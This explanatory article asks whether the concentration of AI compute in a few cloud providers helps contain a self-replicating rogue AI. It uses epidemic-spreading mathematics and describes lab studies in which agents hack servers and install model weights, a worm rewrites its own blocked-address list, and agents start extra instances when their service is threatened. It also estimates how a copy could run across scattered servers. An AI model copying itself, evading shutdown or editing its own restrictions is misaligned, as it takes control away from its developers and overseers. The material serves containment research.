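# Does the concentration of compute in a few cloud providers make rogue AI easier to contain?

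## What would it mean for a rogue AI to spread, and why does it matter who owns the computers?

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs without the permission or control of its developer or any other responsible person. Researchers worry that such a system might copy itself from one computer to the next, as a computer worm does, faster than anyone could remove it. Who owns the computers matters for defence because large AI models, unlike worms, need a lot of specialised hardware, and a few companies own most of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners hold about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. Security specialists have described dependence on a few suppliers as both a safeguard and a weakness.

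A rogue AI is one that acts in ways nobody allowed and nobody can stop, whether its goal is its own or one a person gave it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly used "loss of control" in September 2026 to mean a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

### What a copy needs

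Once training ends, an AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Whoever has the file can run the model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download it), has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Ordinary malware often fits in a few megabytes.

From here on, a "copy" means one running instance of a rogue AI together with whatever it needs to keep running: the weights, the software that runs them, access to a machine, and often some money or a few stolen passwords. Unused weights on a disk don't count as a copy, but they can be used to start one, so defenders who shut down every copy and overlook the files may have to do the work again.

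A computer has to do arithmetic on a model's weights to produce each fragment of text. An ordinary processor can do this slowly, while an accelerator, such as a GPU or TPU, is a chip built to do many of these calculations at once. The weights also have to fit in the memory of the hardware that runs them, so the largest models need several linked accelerators. Because accelerators differ considerably in computing power, analysts measure computing capacity ("compute") in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

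A host is a machine, or a group of linked machines, that can run one copy of the AI. It doesn't have to be a data centre. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments on cheap household devices by a team at the AI company Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities. The team made a single host by splitting a small model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. According to Tom's Hardware, this host ran at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a short word or part of one), so a 300-token reply would take about 13 minutes.

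RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues built for the UK's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out of wherever they are kept, starting up on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. The developer is mainly responsible for guarding the weights, but the owner of the computers has some control over the other three.

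### Renting, breaking in, owning

Many organisations that use accelerators rent them from cloud companies. The largest of these are hyperscalers, which here means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest owners of AI compute. Meta built its data centres mainly for its own products, while the other four rent out much of their compute. A customer opens an account, provides a payment method, chooses a machine and gets remote control of it, often within minutes. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Many cloud companies also sell access to models that they run themselves, but this is of little use to a rogue AI looking for a host, because it has to load its own weights.

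A rogue AI with money could become a cloud provider's customer. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described this case in an Associated Press story, *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (Business Standard, 2026). An AI system arranges with a cloud provider to run on its computers, and either pays for the service itself or runs there without the knowledge of whoever pays. Aguirre said its developer "can't unplug" it. The cloud company can still close the account if it knows which customer to look at.

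A rogue AI could also break into computers, using a stolen password or a software flaw. It would pay nothing, and the victim would pay for the power and hardware. The victim might be a household, a university, or a company that itself rents from a cloud provider. If it is such a company, both the company, which gets an unexpected bill, and the provider have a reason to act. Aguirre expected an escaped system to keep going either by hacking more hardware or by getting money such as Bitcoin. It could easily combine the two routes by stealing money and using it to rent computers.

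Buying computers is slower and more expensive than renting them. Somebody has to order the accelerators, take delivery, and supply a building and electricity, so a rogue AI would need a willing helper, someone it had deceived, or a front company. In return, no cloud provider could cut it off. If whoever has the computers refuses to shut them down, the government has to do it, and it may not be quick. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system.

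### Borrowing from epidemiology

The mathematics of disease can be used to work out whether a population of copies will grow or die out. A host is infected when a copy starts running on it and it had none before. It recovers when that copy stops running because a defender finds it and shuts it down, the rent runs out, or the machine fails. The host can be reinfected if its owner has not fixed the flaw that let the copy in.

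A contact is any link through which a copy on one host could start a copy on another, such as a password that works on both machines or an unpatched flaw on one that the other can reach. An open rental market also creates contacts, and these are unusual because they don't depend on how the machines are networked. Any copy with money can rent from any provider that sells to strangers.

Suppose that an average copy lasts ten days before someone shuts it down, and that it starts a new copy every five days. Each copy then leaves two successors on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R, so here R = 2. Ten copies become 20, then 40, and after ten rounds there are 10,240. If defenders find copies twice as fast, the average life falls to five days, each copy leaves one successor, and the population stays the same size (R = 1). If the average life falls to four days,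 R is 0.8, and the original ten copies produce about 40 more before the line dies out.

The rate at which defenders find and shut down the copies in a given place is the removal rate. If *b* stands for the new copies that one copy starts per day and *μ* for the removal rate per day, then

R = *b* / *μ*.

In the example, *b* is 0.2 and *μ* is 0.1, because a life of ten days means a one-in-ten chance of removal each day. While hosts are plentiful, the population grows at *b* − *μ*, or 10% a day, and doubles about every seven days. Doubling *μ* stops that growth. Defenders can get the same result by halving *b*, for example by making it harder to rent a machine under a false name.

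Much of the theory of epidemics on networks uses a related quantity, the spreading rate λ, which is the rate of infection per contact divided by the rate of recovery. If each host has 20 contacts and a copy spreads to each of them at a rate of 0.01 a day, that again makes 0.2 new copies a day. With a recovery rate of 0.1 a day, λ is 0.1, and R, which is λ times the number of contacts, is 2. The infection dies out only if λ falls below the epidemic threshold, which here is 1/20, or 0.05. This formula assumes that every host has the same number of contacts and that few of them already have a copy. Real networks often have hubs, nodes with far more contacts than most others, which change the calculation.

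Ownership affects R through the removal rate. One copy of an AI may last an afternoon at a company with a large security team, while an identical copy lasts a year on a forgotten server. R therefore depends on where the copies run as well as on the AI itself. It is mostly the owners of the machines who decide how soon anyone looks for a copy and whether anyone is entitled to shut it down.

### Few doors, or one big door

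If only a handful of companies own the hosts, they could check who their customers are, share a description of what a rogue AI looks like when it runs, and each carry out a purge, removing every copy at one provider in a single action. Nobody can do anything similar across millions of home routers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made a version of this argument to Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Ordinary botnets (networks of hijacked devices under one operator) run on other people's machines at little cost, he said, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and compute. Attackers who use a commercial model can have their access cut off, and those who use an open one still have to pay for compute. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". His argument is strongest against a copy that rents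 its compute. If a copy breaks in instead, somebody else pays, and stopping it depends on whether the victim or the provider notices. Large owners may well be better at noticing. The Associated Press story contrasts a company like Google, which could strengthen its defences, with schools, hospitals and water treatment systems, where patching can take years.

Concentrated ownership also means that one breach can expose many computers. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024, a faulty update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, which gives some idea of the scale. Both examples concern software suppliers and not accelerators, so they don't by themselves show that cloud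 computing carries the same risk. An intruder in one customer's cloud account gets only that customer's machines, but an intruder in the systems a provider uses to manage all its customers might get a very large number of hosts at once. It might also be able to mislead the staff responsible for the purge. How much concentration should worry us depends mostly on how likely this second kind of intrusion is.

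Both arguments can be true of the same company at the same time. Which one matters more depends on how well the large owners guard their own systems, how much compute everyone else has, and whether a copy of the AI needs data-centre hardware at all.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He based this on an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm was small, but in passages that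 appear in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei argued that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have done catastrophic damage. He added that similar though milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Several specialists thought he had drawn the wrong lesson. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press. He thought security around the test was extremely lax and that the agents communicated with one another because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the episode on negligence. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, disagrees with this kind of reading, and said in November that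 significant losses of control were already happening.

Misra and Guerrero-Saade may well be right about the cause, but their explanation matters less for containment. A copy that escaped through someone's carelessness, while doing what its training rewarded, still occupies a host, and someone still has to find it and shut it down. Their account gives some reason to expect fewer escapes if developers build better test environments, but it has little bearing on R after an escape.

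Another objection is that a takeover may not be feasible. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet runs on such varied networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to imagine, and that it would help to know what "take over" means in practice. Sabin also noted that Amodei gave few specifics. That complaint is fair, but copies of a rogue AI could do serious harm, and be very hard to remove, while holding a small fraction of the internet.

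John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the Associated Press story that things could get "really out of hand" if a model could replicate itself on other systems, with copies reappearing in Russia as fast as anyone shut them down elsewhere. But he called this completely unrealistic for now, because the most capable models need massive data centres to run and very little infrastructure in the world can host them. If he is right, concentration already provides some containment, because few data centres could run a copy and large companies own many of them.

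Less than three weeks later, on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman described a way around that obstacle. They wrote that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, with "no centralized point to shut off". They expected such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. The ownership of data centres would give defenders almost no way to stop it. The experiments fell well short of demonstrating one. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the model that completed every step in the team's simplified network was the terabyte-sized GLM-5.2, which ran on a separate server and set up a much smaller model on each target. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) noted that the tests also did not show replication through commercial data centres, although Anthropic expects that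 future systems could target the processors there.

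## How well can AI systems copy themselves today, and what does a copy need to run?

In laboratory tests, AI agents (models that can run commands and work through a task unaided) have broken into servers, installed a working model there, and used that model to attack the next server. The servers had no real defences. No leading commercial model copied itself in these tests, because developers keep the weights of those models on computers they control.

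How hard it is for an AI system to copy itself depends mostly on what the copy must include. A large-model copy includes the weights of one of the most capable models, which can take up terabytes. A small-model copy includes the weights of an open-weight model that fits on one or two accelerators, or sometimes on cheaper hardware. An instruction-only copy has no weights, only a few text files and an agent program. The program sends every question to a model that a company runs and sells access to through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over the internet.

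### Breaking in and setting up

The most complete test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one machine and a web application with a planted flaw on another. They gave the agent a single prompt to break into the second machine and set up a working model there, including its weights, the software that runs them and the agent program, and then gave it no further help. A run counted as a success only if the newly installed model answered questions.

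| Model doing the work | Weights it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes out of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
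| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The number after the hyphen in their names is their size in billions of weights. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because the researchers used them through an API and did not have their weights, so these models installed a Qwen model instead. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* blurred this distinction by naming GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 among the models tested and reporting that the successful ones copied their weights. The 81% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well it installs another developer's model. That skill is still worrying, because an agent that cannot access its own weights could leave a weaker system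 running with the same instructions.

The matching 33% rates for Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 are also hard to compare directly, because GPT-5.4 had to move a much bigger file and worked as a single agent, while the Qwen model handed the installation to a second agent with a fresh memory. With 48 runs for Qwen and 36 for GPT-5.4, either true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of its 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124, but the refusals were inconsistent and often disappeared when the researchers described the task differently. Anyone who holds an open model's weights can also train it to stop refusing.

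Breaking into the target was usually easier than getting a model running on it. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse, but got a working model running in only six. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 64% of its runs and got a model running in 19%. When a model that hadn't refused failed after gaining control, it had usually filled its context window or the file transfer had timed out. Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5, mostly got past these obstacles, so smaller models may soon get past them too.

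Air and colleagues also tested whether a new copy could make another. They rented four machines from three cloud companies, none of them a hyperscaler, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. After 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, copies were running on the other three. Each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make. The researchers cite a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that the median company takes ten days to notice an intruder. At one new copy an hour, *b* is 24 a day, and R would be 240 over a ten-day life.

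That number is far too high for the real world, mainly because the researchers supplied each new target. Every prompt named the machine to attack, every machine had a suitable accelerator, and every application had one easy flaw and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated attempts. The applications also stored the login details for the whole server, which real ones rarely do. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have accelerators and that current open models can reach and break into. They did not test whether models could find such servers.

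### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and ServiceNow have tested something closer to a spreading infection. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a small open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine it targets. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and gadgets. On average, it gained control of 23.1 machines and installed its agent on 20.4, or 62% of the network.

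Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have an accelerator. On the other 28, the agent program sent its requests to a model running elsewhere. These machines widened the worm's reach and gave it more places to hide, but they couldn't run the model, so they were not hosts in the sense used here. If defenders had shut down every machine with an accelerator, the agent programs on the rest would have had no model to use, unless the worm had one outside the network.

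The researchers had only 30 accelerators for many parallel tests, so they ran the worm's model on a shared pool of them throughout the experiment. They warn that this may have made the worm look faster than it would be. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a physical accelerator and launched a new agent there in 22 of 32 attempts. The claim that the worm can sustain itself on stolen compute therefore depends on combining two experiments, each fairly convincing. No single run showed it operating entirely on captured machines.

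These targets were also easy to attack, since every machine had at least one planted flaw and none ran antivirus software or other active defences. Yet when the worm correctly identified a flaw, its attack failed 56% of the time, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. At first, the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially, and it then levelled off as the worm reached the hardest targets. However, a network of 33 machines is too small to show much about how a worm would spread on the internet.

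According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), an experimental AI-driven worm found a list of blocked network addresses in its own code and rewrote it without being prompted. The experiment stayed contained because the researchers had put the real barriers in the software underneath the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. Cloud providers control the same layer beneath the virtual machines they rent out.

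### Does a model copy itself unasked?

The two experiments above tested whether systems could spread when people had built or instructed them to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves when their instructions did not mention copying. They put 21 agents in charge of an online service on a cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one, and gave them permission to start more instances of the service. In one setting the service had too much traffic, and in the other an automatic process kept shutting instances down. Each model had ten trials in each setting.

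The researchers concluded that over half of the agents had a marked tendency to start more instances than the task needed, but the same model could behave very differently under heavy traffic than when its service was under threat. Claude Sonnet 4 never started too many instances under heavy traffic but did so in nine out of ten trials under threat, while Qwen-2.5-72B did so in ten out of ten trials under heavy traffic and none under threat. A plain ban on using the cluster's resources cut the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini started another instance from 90% to 20%, but Qwen3-32B still did so in 90%.

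This is weak evidence about rogue AI. Starting more instances is the usual response to heavy traffic, and the agents had permission to do it on machines their operator already controlled. The closed models also ran through outside APIs, so only the agent program was copied, not the weights. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the success rate it measures rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A person deliberately releasing a self-copying agent seems the more immediate danger, though who starts the copying makes little difference to R.

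### Would anyone notice the traffic?

Security specialists objected to the Air and colleagues experiment mainly because of size. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, told the Guardian, as quoted by Futurism, that sending 100 GB across a company's network for each new host would be so noticeable that a skilled attacker would avoid it. He compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less frightening result on a corporate network with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said he thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too many resources.

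O'Reilly is right about most company networks, but less clearly right about the machines a copy would need. Servers with accelerators exist largely to run AI models, and their owners regularly move very large model files onto them. Air and colleagues found no fixed pattern in how their agents moved the 119 GB of Qwen3.5-122B. Some agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, as thousands of legitimate users do, instead of copying it from the machine they were on. A defender could still look for a download that nobody ordered, or an accelerator that is busy when it should be idle, but a university laboratory, for example, may have good accelerators and nobody monitoring them at night.

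Size also matters less for small models than the objection implies. At one byte per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes 27 GB, which a 100 Mbit/s line, about what a good home connection provides, carries in 36 minutes. Model makers often publish their weights at two bytes each, which doubles the size and the time. A model with 10 trillion weights would take 10 TB at one byte per weight and need a little over nine days on the same line. By Mandiant's figure, a typical victim would have noticed the intrusion at about the time the file arrived. At 1 GB/s, a common speed between servers in a data centre, the 10 TB transfer takes 2 hours and 47 minutes.

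| What the copy carries | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 GB/s | Hardware to run it | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 50 KB | under a second | under a second | any small server, plus access to a company's model | little or nothing for the server |
| 27 billion weights | 27 GB | 36 minutes | 27 seconds | one A100 (an older data-centre accelerator) | $1–2 an hour |
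| 122 billion weights | 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes | 2 minutes | two H100s | $5–8 an hour |
| 10 trillion weights (hypothetical) | 10 TB | 9 days | 2 hours 47 minutes | about 160 H100s | $400–640 an hour |

The rents for the two middle rows come from Air and colleagues, and the last row applies their price per H100 to a larger number of chips. The 10 TB size is an assumption, because developers of the most capable closed models don't usually publish model sizes.

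### Running a very large model on scattered machines

A copy of a large model might try to avoid depending on one data centre by spreading itself over ordinary rented or stolen servers. A rough calculation suggests that the connections between them could be fast enough for this.

A standard AI server has eight H100s with 640 GB of memory in total. Twenty such servers could hold the 10 TB model at 500 GB each, with some room left for working data. A language model runs its layers in order, so each server can run its share of the layers and pass the intermediate result to the next.

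- **What has to travel.** For each token, the intermediate result is a list of numbers. If there are 32,768 of them at one byte each, every server sends about 33 KB per token.
- **What the line can carry.** A connection of 1 GB/s carries about 30,000 such results a second. Allowing for delays and imperfect use, take half of that, or 15,000 tokens a second.
- **How much arithmetic a token needs.** Using a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. If this one uses a quarter, a token takes 2 × 10 trillion ÷ 4 = 5 trillion operations, or 250 billion on each of the 20 servers.
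- **How busy the servers are.** At 15,000 tokens a second, each server does 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eight H100s can do about 16 × 10¹⁵ at this precision, so the servers run at 20–25% of their peak.

So the special high-speed cabling of an AI data centre is useful for this job but not essential. The 15,000 tokens a second are a total across many simultaneous conversations, and each conversation would be slower because every token has to pass through all 20 servers in turn. If the servers are in different cities and each step takes 50 milliseconds, one conversation gets about one token a second. An agent could still work, but slowly.

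The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the model used only a sixteenth of its weights per token, the line would still limit the total to 15,000 tokens a second, and the servers would be idle about 94% of the time. On 100 Mbit/s lines, the total would fall to about 190 tokens a second, enough for a handful of agents on hardware that costs over $10,000 a day to rent. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would help most, since the model would then fit on eight to twelve servers, though probably with some loss of quality.

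Fragility is therefore a bigger problem than bandwidth for a copy spread over 20 servers. Suppose the servers have different owners, and each owner has a one-in-ten chance per day of finding the intrusion and shutting the server down. A copy on one server would last ten days on average, but a copy that needs all 20 would lose one about every 12 hours and stop until it found a replacement and loaded 500 GB onto it. Spare servers would help, but each is expensive and is another machine somebody might notice. If all 20 belong to one owner, a single discovery may end the copy at once.

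Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that the world is fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Running a thousand copies of the 10 TB model would take 160,000 H100s, while a thousand copies of Qwen3.6-27B would take a thousand A100s, so his warning is much more plausible for small models.

### Copies that carry only instructions

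Model size is no obstacle to an agent that can copy itself without copying its model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay posted on an AI safety forum in March 2026, describes how this could work with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. About 50 KB of text, covering personality, aims and notes, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. To copy itself, the agent gets a server, installs the freely available program, adds its own text files and starts it. In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her agent to make a copy, and it does so with her cloud account while she sleeps. The same steps work when no user is paying attention, and some hosting services offer small servers for free. The agent would also have to pay for its use of the model, perhaps with its owner's card at first and later with money that it earned or stole. RepliBench had already included this case,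 under the name "API only".

Rob T. Lee's remark that AI agents come with a leash applies most strongly to these copies, because every decision they make requires a call to a model run by another company. That company receives the text of each call and can see which account pays for it. Only a few companies sell models good enough to keep an agent working unsupervised for weeks. If those companies recognised and refused the calls, every copy that relied on them would stop, whatever server or country it was in. Unlike a cloud provider, which has to find a copy on its own machines before it can remove it, a model provider doesn't need to know where the copy is.

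According to the essay, cutting off a rogue agent's access to a model would only partly work. An agent program like OpenClaw can use almost any model, so an agent that loses one provider can switch to another unless all the providers of capable models cut it off at about the same time. Providers may also find it hard to recognise a rogue agent's calls, because thousands of legitimate agents make similar ones and a rogue agent could split its work into pieces that each look innocent. A provider that blocks too readily will cut off paying customers. The essay also lists the hosting company, the agent's sources of money and security flaws in the agent program as places to intervene, though none of these reaches every copy at once.

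How long the providers keep this power depends on the gap between their models and the open ones. An open model good enough for the job can run on hardware that no model provider controls, and the instructions can move to it unchanged. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% in the Air and colleagues test suggests that the gap is narrowing, but that test lasted only hours and supplied the target. A model would need to be much more capable to find new hosts, earn money and avoid detection for months. For now, the providers could probably stop most instruction-only copies they noticed, and the essay advises them to prepare before such copies are common.

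### Which copies need a data centre

In practice, a copy of a large model needs well over a hundred data-centre accelerators with fast connections, and somebody must first steal the weights. A copy that consists only of instructions needs no accelerator of its own, but it calls a model that runs in a data centre, and the operator of that model can refuse to serve it. In both cases, a small number of companies have some power over whether the copy keeps running.

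Copies of small models do not need data-centre accelerators, although they ran on them in the experiments with servers. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B fall below the size that Epoch AI treats as the limit for a top consumer graphics card, although they did not test the models on one. Many data-centre accelerators and consumer cards belong to owners other than the five hyperscalers. Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic studied less powerful hardware, including television boxes and other household devices. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* reports that in their team's tests, a model with only 9 billion weights set up an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2, the only model that completed every step in the simplified network, reached all eight target devices in four of five attempts. Anthropic predicts that small models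 could do as well by the end of 2026.

That prediction deserves some caution. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that the work matched other recent findings but that nobody had independently verified it (*Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*, 2026). The estimate of how far such a worm could spread is also based on only one past botnet and one type of gadget. A model small enough for a television box is much less capable than one that fills a server, and at less than one token a second it would take days to do what a rented A100 does in an hour or so. The worm would probably harm homes and small businesses first, and people there are unlikely to look for it.

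## Why do hubs make an infection hard to stop, and why does treating them first work?

A hub has many contacts, so it is likely to catch an infection early and to catch it again after it recovers. While infected, it can pass the infection on to all of those contacts. Because these two effects multiply, a host with 100 times as many contacts as an ordinary one does about 10,000 times as much to keep an infection going. A few hubs can therefore sustain an infection that would otherwise die out, and defenders who can find them may have to treat only a small part of the network.

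### A puzzle about computer viruses

The mathematics began with an attempt to explain why computer viruses were so hard to get rid of and yet so rare. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied 814 viruses in reports collected by the trade publication Virus Bulletin between February 1996 and March 2000. Many of the viruses disappeared within two months. The rest typically lasted 6 to 14 months, depending on the type, even though antivirus software usually dealt with a new virus within days or weeks. But a surviving virus typically infected one computer in 1,000 or fewer, according to their later book chapter, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*.

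Standard theory had trouble explaining this combination. If every host has the same number of contacts, an infection whose spreading rate λ is above the epidemic threshold λc settles at a share (λ − λc)/λ of all hosts. To infect only one host in 1,000, a virus needs a spreading rate about 0.1% above the threshold. One virus might be that close by chance, but it is hard to believe they all were.

The two physicists suggested that the viruses were spreading on a network with hubs. Viruses often travelled by email, and the internet has a few nodes with an enormous number of links and a great many nodes with only one or two.

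### Deriving the threshold

Their model describes infections that can recur, as when the owner of a machine shuts down a copy of a rogue AI without fixing the flaw that let it in. Epidemiologists call it the SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible.

Let P(k) be the share of hosts that have k contacts, and let ρₖ be the share of those hosts that are infected at a given moment. E[k] is the average number of contacts, and E[k²] is the average of the squared number of contacts. It simplifies the algebra to measure time in units of the average length of an infection. The recovery rate is then 1, and the rate of infection per contact is the spreading rate λ. For hosts with k contacts,

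dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ.

The term −ρₖ represents recovery. The other term represents new infections, which depend on the share of these hosts that are healthy (1 − ρₖ), the number of contacts each has (k), the spreading rate, and the chance that the host at the other end of a contact is infected (Θ).

Θ is larger than the share of all hosts that are infected, because contacts lead disproportionately to hubs. A host with 500 contacts is at the end of 100 times as many links as a host with five, so a randomly chosen link is 100 times as likely to lead to it. Weighting each group of hosts by its number of links gives

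Θ = Σ kP(k)ρₖ / E[k].

At the start of an outbreak almost everyone is healthy, so 1 − ρₖ is close to 1 and we can leave it out. This step, called linearising, turns the equation into

dρₖ/dt ≈ −ρₖ + λkΘ.

Now multiply both sides by kP(k)/E[k] and add up over all values of k. The left side becomes the rate of change of Θ, and the recovery term becomes −Θ. The infection term already had one factor of k, because hosts with more contacts catch the infection more easily. The weighting adds another, because the same hosts pass it on to more others. The result is

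dΘ/dt ≈ (λE[k²]/E[k] − 1)Θ.

The infection grows if the bracket is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The threshold is therefore

λc = E[k] / E[k²].

*Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) derives the same formula by finding when the original equation has a steady state with some hosts still infected. The bracket also gives the reproduction number when contacts are uneven, R = λE[k²]/E[k]. If every host has the same number of contacts, E[k²] equals E[k] squared, so R is again λ times that number.

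### The same average with and without hubs

Two hypothetical networks each have 100,000 hosts, with an average of 10 contacts per host. In the even network, every host has 10 contacts. In the uneven one, 99,000 ordinary hosts have five contacts each and 1,000 hubs have 505 each. The mean square of the number of contacts in the uneven network is 0.99 × 25 + 0.01 × 255,025, or about 2,575, and nearly all of it comes from the hubs.

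| | Even network | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| Average contacts, E[k] | 10 | 10 |
| Average squared contacts, E[k²] | 100 | 2,575 |
| Threshold, λc | 0.1 | 0.0039 |
| Hosts infected in the long run at λ = 0.01 | none | about 2,200 |
| Hosts infected in the long run at λ = 0.1 | none | about 24,000 |

The threshold in the uneven network is about 26 times lower. About 255 of a hub's 505 links lead to other hubs. The 1,000 hubs therefore form a dense network of their own, and the threshold for that network alone is 1/255, or 0.0039. At λ = 0.01, about 62% of the hubs in the model are infected at any time, compared with only 1.6% of the ordinary hosts. Ordinary hosts seldom infect others and mostly catch the infection from hubs.

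Growth is also much faster in the uneven network. Suppose an infection lasts ten days on average and λ is 0.1. The infection narrowly fails to take off in the even network, but in the uneven one R is nearly 26 and infections at first double about every seven hours. This rate can't last long, because the hubs are soon infected. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015), a review of the field, describes simulations in which an infection reaches the hubs first and then spreads to hosts with fewer and fewer contacts. Defenders may therefore have little time to protect the hubs after the first case.

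### When the threshold falls to zero

In many real networks, a few hosts have a huge number of contacts, more have a moderately large number, and very many have a few, with no clear division between hubs and ordinary hosts. A common description is a power law, in which P(k), the share of hosts with k contacts, is proportional to 1/k^γ. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how quickly large hubs become rare, and for the internet and many similar networks it is between 2 and 3. Physicists call such networks scale-free.

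E[k²] is the sum of k² × P(k) over every possible k. On an infinite network, this sum is infinite if γ is 3 or less, because the terms shrink too slowly. If γ is also above 2, the average E[k] is finite, so the threshold, E[k] / E[k²], is zero. An infection then never dies out, however weakly it spreads and however quickly hosts recover.

The infection may still be rare. For a network with γ = 3 in which each host has at least *m* contacts, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that the share of infected hosts is about 2e^(−1/mλ) when λ is small. With *m* = 3, this is about 0.25% at λ = 0.05 and about three in a million at half that spreading rate. A virus on such a network can survive for a very long time while infecting almost no hosts, without its spreading rate being close to any particular value.

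That agrees well with the virus records, but it doesn't show that hubs were the cause. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani inferred the network's shape from the internet's, without a map of who was sending files to whom. They also thought a virus's lifetime depended more on when people adopted safety measures than on when antivirus software came out, and slow updating could keep a virus alive on many kinds of network.

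According to *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations*, the threshold is zero even when hosts don't link at random but tend to link to others with a similar number of contacts, or a very different one, as long as γ is between 2 and 3.

### What the result leaves out

Every real network is finite, so its largest hub can have only a limited number of contacts. This keeps E[k²] finite and the threshold above zero. For γ = 3 and *m* = 3, the formulas in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani give a threshold of about 0.072 for 10,000 hosts, 0.048 for a million and 0.032 for a billion, compared with 0.167 for an even network with the same average of six contacts. So hubs lower the threshold a lot, but further growth of the network lowers it only slowly.

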